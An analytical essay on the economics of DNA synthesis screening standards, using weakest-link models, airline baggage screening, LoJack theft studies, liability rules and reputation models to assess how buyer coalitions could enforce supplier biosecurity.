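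Suppose three suppliers are willing to spend 60, 40 and 5 minutes checking an order if the others do the same. None has a reason to spend more than five. They could also settle at zero, since checking by one supplier achieves nothing if the others do none. Varian considers the stable outcome with the most checking the most likely, because all parties prefer it. He also finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort very burdensome.

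Real suppliers have other reasons to be careful. A company may not want its own DNA in a weapon even if the attacker could have bought the same sequence elsewhere, and some attackers will not know which supplier is laxest. But the model still suggests that an anchor firm should put pressure on the laxest supplier. Persuading the 40-minute supplier to spend an hour would add nothing, while threatening to withdraw orders from the five-minute supplier could improve safety for everyone, provided the anchor firm buys from it.

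Weakest-link problems also change which liability rule works. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Varian shows that strict liability generally fails to produce the right amount of effort in the weakest-link case, because everyone must take care and a party that expects full compensation from somebody else has little reason to. He recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and only those who fall below it pay. This rule also helps the parties settle on one level of care when several are possible. A private standard could do the same for DNA suppliers, especially if courts treated it as evidence of due care.

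### How one supplier's choice affects the others

Kunreuther and Heal study a related problem in which airlines must decide whether to screen baggage. An airline can check its own passengers' bags but has no time to examine bags that arrive from another airline. The Pan Am bomb traveled this way, starting in Malta and changing planes in Frankfurt.

In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, an explosion costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a partner that doesn't screen creates a 10 percent chance of a bomb arriving by transfer. If the partner screens, screening saves an airline an expected 200, which is more than it costs. If the partner doesn't screen, the expected saving is only 180, because a transferred bomb might destroy the plane anyway, so the airline doesn't screen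 either. It is therefore stable for both airlines to screen or for neither to. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could move everyone to the better outcome, where all airlines screen, by requiring its members to screen and to refuse bags from airlines that don't.

The airline model treats the chance of an attack as fixed, so it leaves out displacement, which Kunreuther and Heal include in a shorter discussion of burglary. If a burglar picks at random among ten identical houses, each has a 10 percent chance of a break-in. If one owner installs an alarm and puts up a sign, the burglar picks from the other nine, and the risk to each rises to about 11 percent. Each new alarm gives the remaining owners more reason to buy one.

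A DNA supplier faces both effects. Legal liability resembles the burglary case, because the supplier becomes a more likely target as others become stricter. Regulatory backlash resembles the baggage case, because if other suppliers are lax, a disaster may happen whatever this one does, and its own screening offers little protection against the backlash. When courts rarely make suppliers pay damages, backlash is the larger concern, so each supplier has the least incentive to screen when few others do.

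The airlines need help only to start screening, because once both do, neither wants to stop. If screening cost 250, an airline would save money by dropping it even if its partner continued, so the association would have to keep enforcing the rule. Similarly, if screening costs a DNA supplier more than it saves, the anchor firm's threat to withdraw orders has to be permanent.

### Counting sales and counting suppliers

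A standard's coverage can mean the share of sales it covers or the share of suppliers, and the two can differ greatly. Buyers naturally ask about sales, because their leverage depends on orders. An attacker looking for a single seller cares more about how many suppliers remain outside the standard.

Suppose two large suppliers fill 45,000 orders each and eight small ones fill 1,250 each. If only the large suppliers screen, the standard covers 90 percent of sales but only 20 percent of suppliers. An attacker who picks one of the ten suppliers at random has an 80 percent chance of reaching one that does not screen.

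Loke reported that four companies controlled 80 percent of the DNA market, and IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. If both figures described the same market, a standard adopted by those four companies would cover 80 percent of sales but only 2 percent of suppliers. The figures come from different years and may define the market differently, but those differences can't explain much of such a large gap between sales and suppliers covered.

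Fixed costs affect how far coverage by suppliers differs from coverage by sales. At a margin of $100 per order, a supplier with 1,250 orders a year can pay at most $125,000 in annual fixed costs. If every supplier needs a $3 million laboratory, companies that small cannot exist, and buyers who exceed the critical mass eventually drive every lax supplier out of business. Coverage by suppliers then approaches 100 percent. If fixed costs are low, a standard can cover nearly all sales and still leave many lax suppliers for attackers to target.

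However, attackers may not be equally likely to choose every company on a list. An inexperienced attacker might go straight to the best-known company, much as an ordinary customer would. Coverage by sales is the better measure for that kind of attacker.

### The argument that 80 percent of suppliers is enough

IFP argues that screening is still useful when one supplier doesn't do it. Its essay, written by staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, proposes that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both their orders and their customers by 2030. It also calls for "strategic ambiguity", meaning that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen, and for 90 percent of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

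The argument depends on what can happen to an attacker besides being refused a sale. Some attackers may never place an order because they fear an investigation. Others may try, and the supplier may report them to the police. A model developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande follows an attacker through these possibilities. The attacker may give up at the start, find a lax supplier deliberately or by chance, or get past a supplier whose screening fails. An attacker who fails can try again unless the police intervene or the attacker becomes discouraged.

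IFP reports that raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent of suppliers achieves almost nothing in this model, while the benefits increase rapidly beyond 50 or 60 percent. It describes 80 percent as a target and says that nothing special happens at exactly that point. The published appendix lists the model's steps but not the probabilities assigned to them.

Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen orders, each screening supplier has a 90 percent chance of stopping a dangerous one, and the attacker chooses a supplier at random. The chance that the order is blocked is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, so a single attempt succeeds 28 percent of the time. If the attacker makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.72³, or about 63 percent.

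Reporting blocked attempts greatly reduces the attacker's chance of success. If every blocked attempt leads to a report that ends the attacker's effort, the chance stays at 28 percent however many attempts the attacker planned. If half of them do, the chance over three attempts is about 42 percent.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Success in one attempt | Success within three attempts, no reports | Success within three attempts, half of blocks end the effort |
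|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% | 99.4% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 91% | 70% |
| 80% | 28% | 63% | 42% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% | 17% |

These numbers support IFP's view that low coverage is poor value. With three attempts and no reports, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent of suppliers reduces the attacker's chances of success by half a percentage point, while raising it from 80 to 100 percent reduces them by 36 points. The difference comes from the repeated attempts, since every additional 10 percent of suppliers has the same effect on a single attempt.

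They give less support to the idea that 80 percent is enough. A patient attacker whom nobody reports will eventually succeed at any of these levels, so security depends heavily on whether the police learn of a blocked order and act on it. That part of the system is unfinished. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) says that Sentinel Bio is still looking to develop ways of passing signs of misuse to law enforcement.

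Whether attackers can tell which suppliers screen matters as much as coverage. If one attacker in four can identify a supplier that doesn't screen, the average chance that one attempt succeeds rises from 28 to 46 percent. If every attacker can, 80 percent coverage stops nobody who is determined to buy, and the weakest-link view is correct.

IFP concludes that governments must make screening mandatory, because two decades of voluntary efforts have not reached enough suppliers. The United States, China and the European Union have about 69 percent of gene-length suppliers. Even if every supplier in all three screened, about a third of the suppliers elsewhere would also have to screen for the total to reach 80 percent. China alone has 33 percent, and Mehta and Hopkins list it among the markets with no policy. Anchor firms might still do better than past voluntary efforts, because a supplier that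 could lose its largest customer isn't free to ignore a rule.

### What stolen cars can and cannot show

IFP's main evidence for ambiguity comes from LoJack, a radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. American owners had it hidden in their vehicles, so thieves could not tell which cars carried one. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack was available, especially in central cities. According to IFP, fewer than 2 percent of cars in those cities had the device.

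The comparison between car thieves and bioterrorists is weakened by the fact that hidden protection at low coverage deters people who repeat their crime. If 2 percent of cars have a transmitter, a thief who steals 50 cars a year has a 64 percent chance of taking at least one of them, while a thief who wants only one car has a 2 percent chance. An attacker who needs only one delivery of DNA can reasonably take that risk. IFP's 80 percent target avoids much of this problem, but LoJack's success at low coverage is then poor evidence for the target.

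Ford's use of LoJack in Mexico provides a test of what happens when everyone knows which cars are protected. Ford installed LoJack in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, compared theft rates before and after the change using insurers' reports from 1999 to 2004. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by about 22 a year, offsetting 18 percent of the reduction. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear evidence that thieves turned to other models.

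About 18 percent of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere, even though the protection was publicly known. This is evidence against the assumption that every attacker moves to the next target. But the thieves seem to have wanted particular models, probably for parts, and the unprotected ones were in other states. A DNA buyer can order from a distant supplier without traveling, and a sequence is equally useful whoever makes it. Displacement could therefore be much higher among DNA suppliers.

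The value of the target also matters. In Varian's contest between one attacker and one defender, each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it would gain by winning. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender must do everything possible and the attacker keeps trying. A single supplier has a high ratio because most of the harm from a successful attack would fall on other people. An anchor firm that fears losing its whole business to a regulatory backlash has more to gain from each hour of checking, and society as a whole has even more to gain.

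### Informing buyers without informing attackers

A buyer who wants to enforce a standard has to know which suppliers follow it. Publishing a list of those suppliers is the easiest way to tell every buyer, and it rewards careful suppliers with new customers. IFP opposes such lists because attackers can also use them to see which suppliers to avoid.

Suppose 80 of 100 suppliers screen and a public list names 60 of them. An attacker who avoids the list has 40 suppliers left, of which only 20 screen. If screening detects 90 percent of attempts, the chance that one attempt succeeds rises from 28 to 55 percent. Like an alarm sign outside a house, the list diverts the attacker to targets that are less likely to be protected. A complete list would leave the attacker only suppliers that do not screen.

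The 2024 US federal framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening let suppliers disclose their compliance publicly or privately. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, an online guide to the framework, links to a list of suppliers that said they complied. The Center's *Providers* (2025) explains that a supplier could give its statement to the federally funded customer and the agency paying for the research instead of publishing it. An anchor firm could likewise ask for confidential proof of compliance as part of a contract.

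Secrecy weakens a supplier's own reasons to screen. Kunreuther and Heal report that a LoJack buyer received less than a tenth of the benefit the device brought to society, since thieves avoided other people's cars too. Similarly, a supplier that screens secretly gains no reputation for safety, and attackers are as likely to approach it as any other supplier. Secrecy makes partial coverage more effective, but it also increases the need for a buyer or a government to insist on screening.

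The conflict disappears if every supplier complies, because a list of compliant suppliers then no longer helps attackers find one that doesn't comply. A buyer coalition that exceeds the critical mass can safely publish its list once the last lax supplier has closed or started to comply. Until then, the coalition can publish the standard and keep the names of the suppliers that follow it private. IFP favors national mandates partly because they create a similar uncertainty for attackers, who must assume that any supplier in the country may screen, even if some break the law.

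### Rules that age

Attackers can learn from failed attempts and adopt new technology, so a supplier may comply fully with a standard that protects less each year. In Engelhardt and Maurer's notation, *ρ* can rise while *r* stays the same. By contrast, a tuna boat can follow the same dolphin-safe rule for decades because dolphins do not try to defeat it.

Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that many current screening protocols might be inadequate without further patches because of advances over the previous six months, including more capable AI agents. They said they would give screening a lower priority if it proved less robust than they had hoped.

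Suppose coverage stays at 80 percent of suppliers, but the chance that a covered supplier detects an attempt falls from 90 to 60 percent. A single random attempt then succeeds 52 percent of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 89 percent of the time. A buyer that looks only at how many suppliers follow the standard would see no change.

A standard that requires suppliers to pass regularly updated tests should go out of date more slowly than one that prescribes a method. Suppliers have to keep improving their checks to pass, while the text of the standard can stay the same. Somebody still has to decide what the tests include. According to IFP, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, toolmakers, policymakers and scientists, has classified more than 1.1 million sequences by risk and will need to update that work regularly.

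Updates also add a yearly cost that doesn't depend on how much a supplier sells. If each of the three suppliers in the invented market spends $300,000 a year on them, that comes to $9 an order. A lax supplier avoids this cost, so if the market price rises by $9, its margin grows to $109. It then needs only about 27,500 orders, and the critical mass rises from 70 to a little over 72 percent. Strict buyers must therefore make up a somewhat larger share of the market to sustain a standard that keeps up with attackers than one that doesn't change.

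## How strict a standard companies choose, and who writes it

A coalition of buyers large enough to impose a standard must still decide how strict to make it. Engelhardt and Maurer compare the strictness that profit-seeking buyers would choose with the level best for society, counting costs and benefits to everyone. They first assume that the buyers are identical and know their suppliers' costs, so all the buyers want the same level.

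### Full and partial liability

The drug companies in the model do not pay damages after a disaster, but they pay for the risk through the price of DNA.

Suppose a disaster would cause $10 billion of damage, and an extra check costing suppliers $600,000 a year would lower its yearly probability by 1 in 10,000. The check prevents an expected $1 million of damage a year. If courts always make suppliers pay for all the damage, the check saves them an expected $400,000 a year after its cost. Competition passes the saving on to the drug companies that buy from them, so these companies want the check even if they care only about price.

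Proposition 1 generalizes this result. With full liability and no risk of a backlash, buyers choose the socially best level of strictness. If *p*(*r*) is the price of an order under a standard of strictness *r*, buyers and society both want the *r* that minimizes it, where *p*′(*r*) = 0.

Proposition 2 is that partial liability leads buyers to choose too lax a standard. If courts collect only 20 percent of the damages, the same check saves suppliers $200,000 in damages but still costs them $600,000. The check would raise the price of DNA, so the drug companies reject it, even though it would have left society $400,000 a year better off. For synthetic DNA, courts may be able to collect only a very small share of the damages.

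### What fear of a backlash adds

The drug companies also have their own reason to want security, because a regulatory backlash could wipe out their future profits. But they would not consider the losses to patients who would miss out on new drugs as a result.

If a disaster would destroy $100 billion of value, and the companies keep 30 percent of that value as profit, then cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 million to society and $30 million to the companies. They will refuse a measure that does this for $50 million. Sharing the cost does not help, because ten equal companies would each pay $5 million to protect an expected $3 million.

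In symbols, a company that buys *x* orders of DNA for its research chooses *r* to maximize

*τ*(*r*)[*σηW* − *px*].

Here *τ*(*r*) is the probability that the industry avoids a shutdown, *σ* is the probability that the research produces a drug, *W* is the total value of that drug to the company and its customers, and *η* is the share of *W* that the company keeps. The company tightens the standard until

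*τ*′(*r*)[*σηW* − *px*] = *τ*(*r*)*xp*′(*r*).

The left side is the profit that a slightly stricter standard protects, and the right side is the extra cost of DNA. If each drug has a single seller, society's equation has *W* in place of *ηW*. This makes the left side larger, so society wants a stricter standard than the company does (Proposition 3).

The two levels are the same only if *η* = 1, which would require a monopolist that charges every customer the most that customer would pay. More market power therefore brings the private standard closer to the socially best one. If the companies in the example kept 60 percent of the value, they would accept the $50 million measure, although their customers would pay for it through higher drug prices.

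Proposition 4 combines partial liability with backlash. Engelhardt and Maurer accept that fear of a backlash leads companies to choose a stricter standard, but they argue that it raises the socially best level even more, because society has a second loss to avoid. They conclude that backlash widens the gap between the standard companies choose and the socially best one. They argue this in words, without a formal proof, and a simplified calculation shows that the conclusion does not always hold.

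In this example, an industry has a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster that would do $10 billion of damage. Each additional check costs $1 million a year and halves the remaining chance of disaster. A backlash, if there is one, destroys a further $100 billion, and 30 percent of that loss falls on the companies. The last column adds the cost of the checks to the expected losses.

| Share of damages courts collect | Loss from backlash | Checks best for society | Checks companies choose | Yearly cost to society of the companies' choice |
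|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 6 | 2 | $27 million |
| 5% | $100 billion | 10 | 8 | $12 million |
| 50% | None | 6 | 5 | $8 million |
| 50% | $100 billion | 10 | 8 | $12 million |

When courts collect half the damages, backlash widens the gap from one check to two and costs society more, as Engelhardt and Maurer predict. When courts collect only 5 percent, backlash narrows the gap from four checks to two and leaves society better off, even counting the damage the backlash would do. In this example, the gap narrows whenever the companies' share of the lost value is larger than the share of damages that courts collect. Weak liability is more realistic for DNA, so fear of a backlash may do more good there than Proposition 4 implies. Full liability would still be better for society, leading the companies to choose all six checks at a yearly cost to society of about $7.6 million.

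### When buyers want different levels

Engelhardt and Maurer's intuition is that a company with more to gain from its research also has more to lose from a disaster, so it should want a stricter standard. But a large company may also buy more DNA, in which case the higher price of a stricter standard hurts it more. Under Proposition 6, if each company pays only a price per order, the company with the higher expected profit per order wants the stricter standard.

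The company with more at stake can therefore be the one that objects. For example, a rule might add $100 to the price of each order and reduce the chance of a shutdown by 0.3 percentage points. A company that expects $50 million from research using 1,000 orders would pay $100,000 to reduce its expected loss by $150,000. A company that expects $80 million from research using 4,000 orders would pay $400,000 to reduce its expected loss by $240,000, so it would oppose the rule.

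In Engelhardt and Maurer's example, each additional order improves the chance of success by less than the one before. The expected profit per order then equals *px*, so the company with the more valuable drug, which also places more orders, always wants the stricter rule. They add a condition on how much more valuable the drug must be, but that condition results from an error in a derivative. They count the effect on profit of the fall in orders when the price rises, although a small change in orders does not affect profit when a company is already buying the most profitable number.

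These differences matter because a coalition needs a critical mass. Four buyers in the invented market of 100,000 orders might have the following shares of demand and limits on what they would pay for security:

| Buyer | Share of orders | Highest acceptable cost per order |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $50 |
| B | 25% | $40 |
| C | 20% | $15 |
| D | 25% | $5 |

A and B together have 55 percent of demand, which is too little to impose a standard on their own. They need C's support, which limits the cost of the rule to $15 an order. A lax supplier could then earn up to $115 an order and would need about 26,100 orders to cover its $3 million of fixed costs. The critical mass is therefore 74 percent, and the three buyers just exceed it with 75 percent. C has the fewest orders but decides how strict the standard will be. The buyers that care most about security get their preferred level only if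 they control a critical mass without less concerned buyers.

### Whether a strict rule or a lax one keeps newcomers out

Buyers that do not know their suppliers' security costs have to choose among the standards that suppliers propose. In Proposition 5, Engelhardt and Maurer claim that established suppliers may use their proposal to keep newcomers out, but they contradict themselves about how. In the abstract of their working paper, they write that proposing a high standard may deter entry, but in the body they argue that a low one does. They give no proof of the proposition, writing only "formal proof to be added."

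The argument for a low standard follows from their formula for a supplier's minimum efficient scale, √(2*e*/*r*), where *e* is the supplier's expected liability. A stricter standard raises *r* and lowers *e*, so each supplier needs fewer orders and the market has room for more suppliers. Engelhardt and Maurer set the probability of a disaster at 1/(1 + *r*) and divide the liability equally among *m* suppliers. Together, the suppliers then need

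√(2*mL*/[*r*(1 + *r*)])

orders, where *L* is the cost of a disaster. Let *L* be 10,000 in the model's units, and let buyers place 120 orders whatever the price. At *r* = 1, one supplier needs 100 orders and two need 141, so only one can survive. At *r* = 2, four suppliers need about 115 orders among them, so all four can survive. An established supplier that wants the market to itself should propose the lower standard.

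This result depends on treating compliance as a cost per order and liability as a fixed cost. But a supplier may have to buy software, hire a security team and pay for a yearly audit before it fills its first order. Compliance is then a fixed cost too, and a strict rule can keep newcomers out.

The invented market shows both effects. Each supplier has ordinary fixed costs of $3 million a year and a margin of $100. Its expected liability is $1 million a year under a lax rule and $200,000 under a strict one. The strict rule costs each supplier either $20 an order, which it adds to the price, or $2.5 million a year, which it pays out of its margin.

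| Rule | Orders needed if suppliers pay for disasters | Suppliers the market can support | Orders needed if suppliers never pay | Suppliers the market can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 40,000 | 2 | 30,000 | 3 |
| Strict, $20 an order | 32,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 3 |
| Strict, $2.5 million a year | 57,000 | 1 | 55,000 | 1 |

If suppliers pay for disasters, a third supplier could survive under a strict rule with costs per order but not under the lax rule. Only one supplier could survive under a strict rule with fixed costs. A strict rule excludes suppliers when it raises their fixed costs by more than it reduces their expected liability, and in this example that reduction is $800,000 a year. If courts never collect damages, there is no liability to reduce, and every dollar of fixed compliance costs makes it harder to enter. The version in the abstract therefore looks more plausible for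 an industry with weak liability and expensive security systems, while the version in the body requires suppliers to expect to pay for disasters.

The strict rule can be profitable for the supplier that remains, even though both suppliers' costs rise equally. Under the lax rule, two suppliers with 50,000 orders each would earn $1 million a year. Under the strict rule with fixed costs, a single supplier with 100,000 orders would earn $4.3 million, before any price increase. Hviid and Olczak (2015) prove a general version of this result in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*. Let *π*(*n*) be each company's yearly profit before fixed costs when *n* companies compete. With free entry, one more company could not cover its fixed costs, so each existing company earns at most *π*(*n*) − *π*(*n* + 1) after fixed costs. If fixed costs rise to *π*(*n*), one company leaves and each of the others earns *π*(*n*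 − 1) − *π*(*n*). That is more than before if each additional competitor reduces profits by less than the previous one did, as in most standard models of oligopoly.

A company benefits from raising everyone's fixed costs only if it is among those that stay in the market. Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals can predict it will stay, because a company that planned to leave would have no reason to raise those costs. A rival that sees the company raise them should therefore leave first.

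Costs per order usually give an established supplier no such advantage if they rise equally for everyone, but they can if small suppliers pay more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, study a dominant company surrounded by small competitors and mention mandatory product standards as a way to exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company itself. The strategy pays if it lets the dominant company raise its price, without losing sales, by more than its own average cost rises. The possible price increase is

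Δ*c*/(1 + *ε*/[(1 − *s*)*ε*ₛ]),

where Δ*c* is the increase in the small competitors' marginal cost and *s* is the dominant company's share of the market. *ε* and *ε*ₛ are the percentage changes in total demand and in the small competitors' output when the price changes by 1 percent. With *s* = 0.6, *ε* = 0.5 and *ε*ₛ = 2, a screening rule that costs small suppliers $20 an order lets the dominant one charge about $12 more. If it has automated its screening and pays only $8 an order, it gains about $4 on every sale.

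According to Maurer, scholars agree that the strict food standards supermarkets imposed in Europe were burdensome enough to drive many small farmers out of the market. Because the supermarkets imposed the standards, this is not evidence that large farms designed them to get rid of small ones.

The later version of Engelhardt and Maurer's paper does not make clear which of their two claims they meant. They presented the working paper in Los Angeles in June 2012 and the later version in Göttingen the same year. In the Göttingen abstract, they again write that established suppliers may deter entry with a high standard, but they do not explain why.

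They advise buyers to almost always choose the strictest standard on offer. They reason that a newcomer would propose a strict standard only if it could make a profit under it, so the proposal is a sign that security is affordable. They also expect stricter rules to bring in more competitors and reduce prices. They cite the DNA industry, where younger companies proposed a stricter standard than the established companies did.

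That advice is sound if a lax rule keeps newcomers out. But if compliance is mainly a fixed cost, a buyer that automatically picks the strictest proposal could end up with a single supplier. It would then pay more and could no longer enforce any standard by threatening to switch suppliers. A buyer should therefore consider who made the proposal. A strict standard from a small newcomer is better evidence that security is affordable than the same standard from the largest company in the industry.

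The younger DNA companies may also have wanted strict screening because their leaders believed in it, regardless of its effect on entry. Engelhardt and Maurer point out in a footnote that the cost of a standard grows with a company's revenue, while executives' pay grows more slowly, so they expect small companies to act on their chief executives' personal views more often than large ones do.

### Why buyers let others write the rules

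Buyers often let suppliers help draft the standard so that they don't have to judge competing proposals. Suppliers know which precautions work and what they cost, but they have reason to keep this to themselves. Puller (2006) describes a company deciding whether to use an innovation to influence regulation. If the company shows that a better method exists, the regulator may tighten the rule, which raises the company's own costs (the ratchet effect) but may raise its rivals' costs by more. The company's incentive to influence the standard depends on which effect is larger.

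Maurer recounts that the European supermarkets that wrote the first food safety standards after the mad cow scandals knew little about what was feasible. Suppliers did not want to tell them, because the retailers could use the information to demand more concessions. The retailers responded in part by announcing targets several years ahead. Suppliers that improved sooner were more likely to win contracts, which gave them a reason to reveal what they could do. The retailers also opened the main standards bodies to suppliers, who gained roughly as much power as the retailers and could block or soften new demands. In very technical fields, such as synthetic DNA, customers may let suppliers alone decide how strict the standard is.

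Delegation can weaken security, because a supplier that helps write the standard can steer it toward checks it already performs or requirements its competitors would struggle to afford. The buyer learns more about what is possible but gives up some control over how strict the standard will be.

Companies also share power to gain credibility. Shoppers are more likely to believe that a company behaves well if an independent group vouches for it, so companies have brought campaign groups into their schemes. In the 1990s the food company Unilever worked with WWF to create the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies fisheries. A fishery may pay up to $500,000 for a plan to meet the council's principles, and each plan sets between 80 and 100 performance goals. Fishing companies and environmental groups bargain over those goals, and both threaten to leave if their demands are not met.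 The council's board has to take both threats seriously because it needs fisheries to certify and campaigners to endorse the certificate.

A member's threat to leave gives it influence only if the others need it to stay. In the invented market, C could demand a weaker rule because the coalition would fall below its critical mass without C. A buyer with 1 percent of orders might have no such power, but a respected campaign group could have a great deal even if it buys nothing. Many standards bodies say they decide by consensus, but Maurer notes that prominent ones sometimes accept a three-to-one majority. He takes this as a hint that such bodies try not to alienate so many members that the scheme would collapse.

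Negotiations on the common coffee code worked in a similar way. Thirty-five large coffee companies, producers and campaign groups took part. Maurer describes participants offering to join if others did, threatening to walk out and, in a few cases, leaving. A professional staff looked for points on which the parties might agree. In 2004 the parties settled on a baseline standard that banned certain "unacceptable practices" and committed members to improve others over time. Earlier ethical labels had served only the roughly 10 percent of consumers who would pay extra. The new standard was unlikely to start at a demanding level because everyone from Kraft to the growers had to accept it.

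### Competition between standards

Members who walk out can also set up a rival standard, and Maurer sees some benefits in this. Companies can see what a rule costs in practice, which they might otherwise argue about for years. Every standard also needs both suppliers and buyers, so the backers of rival standards tend to court each other's supporters, and the standards become more alike. In the food industry, improvements to one standard often spread to the others.

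Supermarkets' attempts to agree on a single standard show how hard it is to get rid of competing standards. Retailers created joint standards for Britain in 1996, for Germany and France in 2002 and for the United States in 2003. In 2004, thirteen large retailers tried to replace all three with a new one, but the older standards stayed in use and the industry had four. Retailers had also set up the Global Food Safety Initiative in 2000 to certify which standards were acceptable. By 2006 it had certified all four, and they covered roughly 65 percent of the world's retail food sales.

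When buyers accept several standards, a supplier can choose the easiest. Engelhardt and Maurer suggest that only the lowest accepted standard is then binding. That may be tolerable for food, since a farm that follows a stricter standard still produces safer food for the people who eat it. The problem is more serious when an attacker can seek out the supplier with the weakest checks. If a buyers' group accepts one standard that stops 90 percent of attempts and another that stops 60 percent, an attacker who knows which suppliers follow the weaker one has a 40 percent chance of success, however many suppliers follow the stronger one. A security coalition that recognizes several standards would therefore need to set a common minimum and keep raising it.

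Companies may also create a standard to stop a stricter one from spreading. Engelhardt and Maurer cite the economist Michael Conroy's argument that the coffee, forestry, fishing and clothing industries wrote industry-wide standards to keep stronger, activist-backed ones from becoming dominant. The activists' standards may still have made the rules stricter overall, since the companies might have written none without them. But in such a contest, companies do best by writing the least demanding rule that buyers and the public will accept, which may be well below what would be best for society.

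### Consumers as a "shadow electorate"

Maurer argues that consumers act as a "shadow electorate," limiting what companies can get away with much as voters limit politicians. He adds that about as many Americans regularly shop at Target as vote in midterm elections. In an oligopoly, companies often avoid competing on price but still compete on quality and reputation. Since rival brands cost about the same, shoppers can switch overnight, and a company that ignores their views on dolphins or working conditions loses sales. In the extreme case, this competition leaves companies no profit beyond a normal return on their investment, so executives cannot follow their own preferences.

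He does not claim that every industry works this way. A monopolist's customers have no competitor to switch to, and its executives can do much as they like as long as the company breaks even. To show that a shadow electorate exists in an industry, he would look for evidence that executives fear consumer outrage and that competition over things other than price has kept profits down.

Canned tuna comes close to his description because it is sold under brands that shoppers can easily switch between. Synthetic DNA is very different because a patient does not know which company made the DNA used to develop a drug, or how that company checked its customers. If the drug is under patent, the patient may also have no equivalent brand to switch to.

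Consumers would also learn very little from experience. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of a disaster was 3 in 100,000 when every supplier was strict and 1 in 5,000 when attackers all found a lax one. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one disaster is 0.06 percent in the first case and 0.4 percent in the second, so consumers would almost certainly see none in either case. Shoppers can't easily judge food safety either, but contaminated food soon makes people ill, and inspectors can often trace it.

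Better labels would not easily solve this problem, because a public list of careful suppliers would also help attackers find the others. An independent group could inspect suppliers in confidence and vouch for buyers whose suppliers pass, as campaign groups have done for tuna and other fish. Consumers would then have to trust the group's judgment about how much security is enough, with no way to check it.

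The public expresses its view on security most clearly through a regulatory backlash, but a backlash comes only after a disaster and does not single out the careless companies. Many people who would suffer in an attack also never buy the industry's products, so they have no vote in Maurer's sense.

Executives' views matter more when consumers don't apply pressure. Engelhardt and Maurer write that idealistic executives clearly drove the DNA industry's effort to set a standard. Such executives may choose a stricter rule than profit alone would justify, which could offset some of the shortfall that Propositions 2 and 3 predict. But their successors could weaken the rule without losing customers over it.

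## How compliance is checked and cheating punished

A supplier that has agreed to a standard can save money by secretly ignoring it. An anchor firm's threat to withdraw its orders deters this only if the firm can detect it.

### When honesty pays

In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, the economist Carl Shapiro (1983) worked out when a company has a reason to keep this kind of promise. He studied markets in which buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. A company with a good reputation can cut quality and keep charging the old price until buyers notice. It will stay honest if buyers notice at once, so that cheating earns nothing, or if the future business it would lose is worth more than the money it would save.

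Let *s* be the cost a company saves by cheating for a year, *π* its yearly profit from honest business and *r* the interest rate. Future honest profits are worth *π*/*r* today. If buyers discover cheating in a given year with probability *d*, honesty pays when

*d* × *π*/*r* > *s*.

To deter cheating, the chance of detection times the value of the lost business must exceed the cost saved. This condition rearranges a formula in Shapiro's 1980 working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*.

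Suppose a supplier could save $1 million a year by skipping its security checks, and its honest business earns $1 million a year. At 5 percent interest, that business is worth $20 million, so the chance of detection must exceed 5 percent a year to deter cheating. If only an attack would expose the supplier, and the chance of one is 1 percent a year, cheating costs it an expected $200,000 a year, far less than it saves. If test purchases catch 30 percent of cheats each year, the expected loss is $6 million, and the supplier does better to carry out the checks.

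Buyers also have to act on what they find. If they cancel their orders in only one case in ten, a 30 percent chance of detection becomes a 3 percent chance of punishment. The expected loss falls to $600,000, and cheating becomes profitable again.

The condition is a problem for Maurer's theory that thin margins make suppliers obedient, because thin margins also leave a supplier with less to lose. In the invented market of 100,000 orders, each of the three suppliers earned about $333,000 a year, which is worth $6.7 million at 5 percent interest. If a standard costs $20 an order and the price rises to cover it, a supplier that cheats saves about $667,000 a year. The chance of detection must then exceed 10 percent to deter cheating. If the supplier would also lose $8 million of equipment with no resale value, a chance just under 5 percent is enough. High fixed costs therefore help enforcement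 when a ruined supplier could not recover them.

Buyers can give a supplier more reason to be honest by paying it more than its costs. Shapiro's formula puts the necessary premium at *rs*/*d*, with *s* now the saving per order. If skipping a check saves the supplier $20 an order, the premium is $100 an order when the yearly chance of detection is 1 percent and $3.33 when it is 30 percent. Testing will usually cost a buyer with many orders less than the larger premium.

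A legal minimum also reduces the premium, because it limits how much cheating can save. If an enforced law already requires $12 worth of the $20 check, cheating on the private standard saves only $8. The premiums then fall to $40 and $1.33.

### Why carelessness is hard to see

Shapiro gives safety features as an example of a quality that buyers may be unable to judge even after a purchase. Screening is an extreme case. A coffee company can taste what it buys, but a laboratory that receives the right DNA learns nothing about how the supplier treats suspicious customers, so it can't tell a careless supplier from a careful one until someone attacks.

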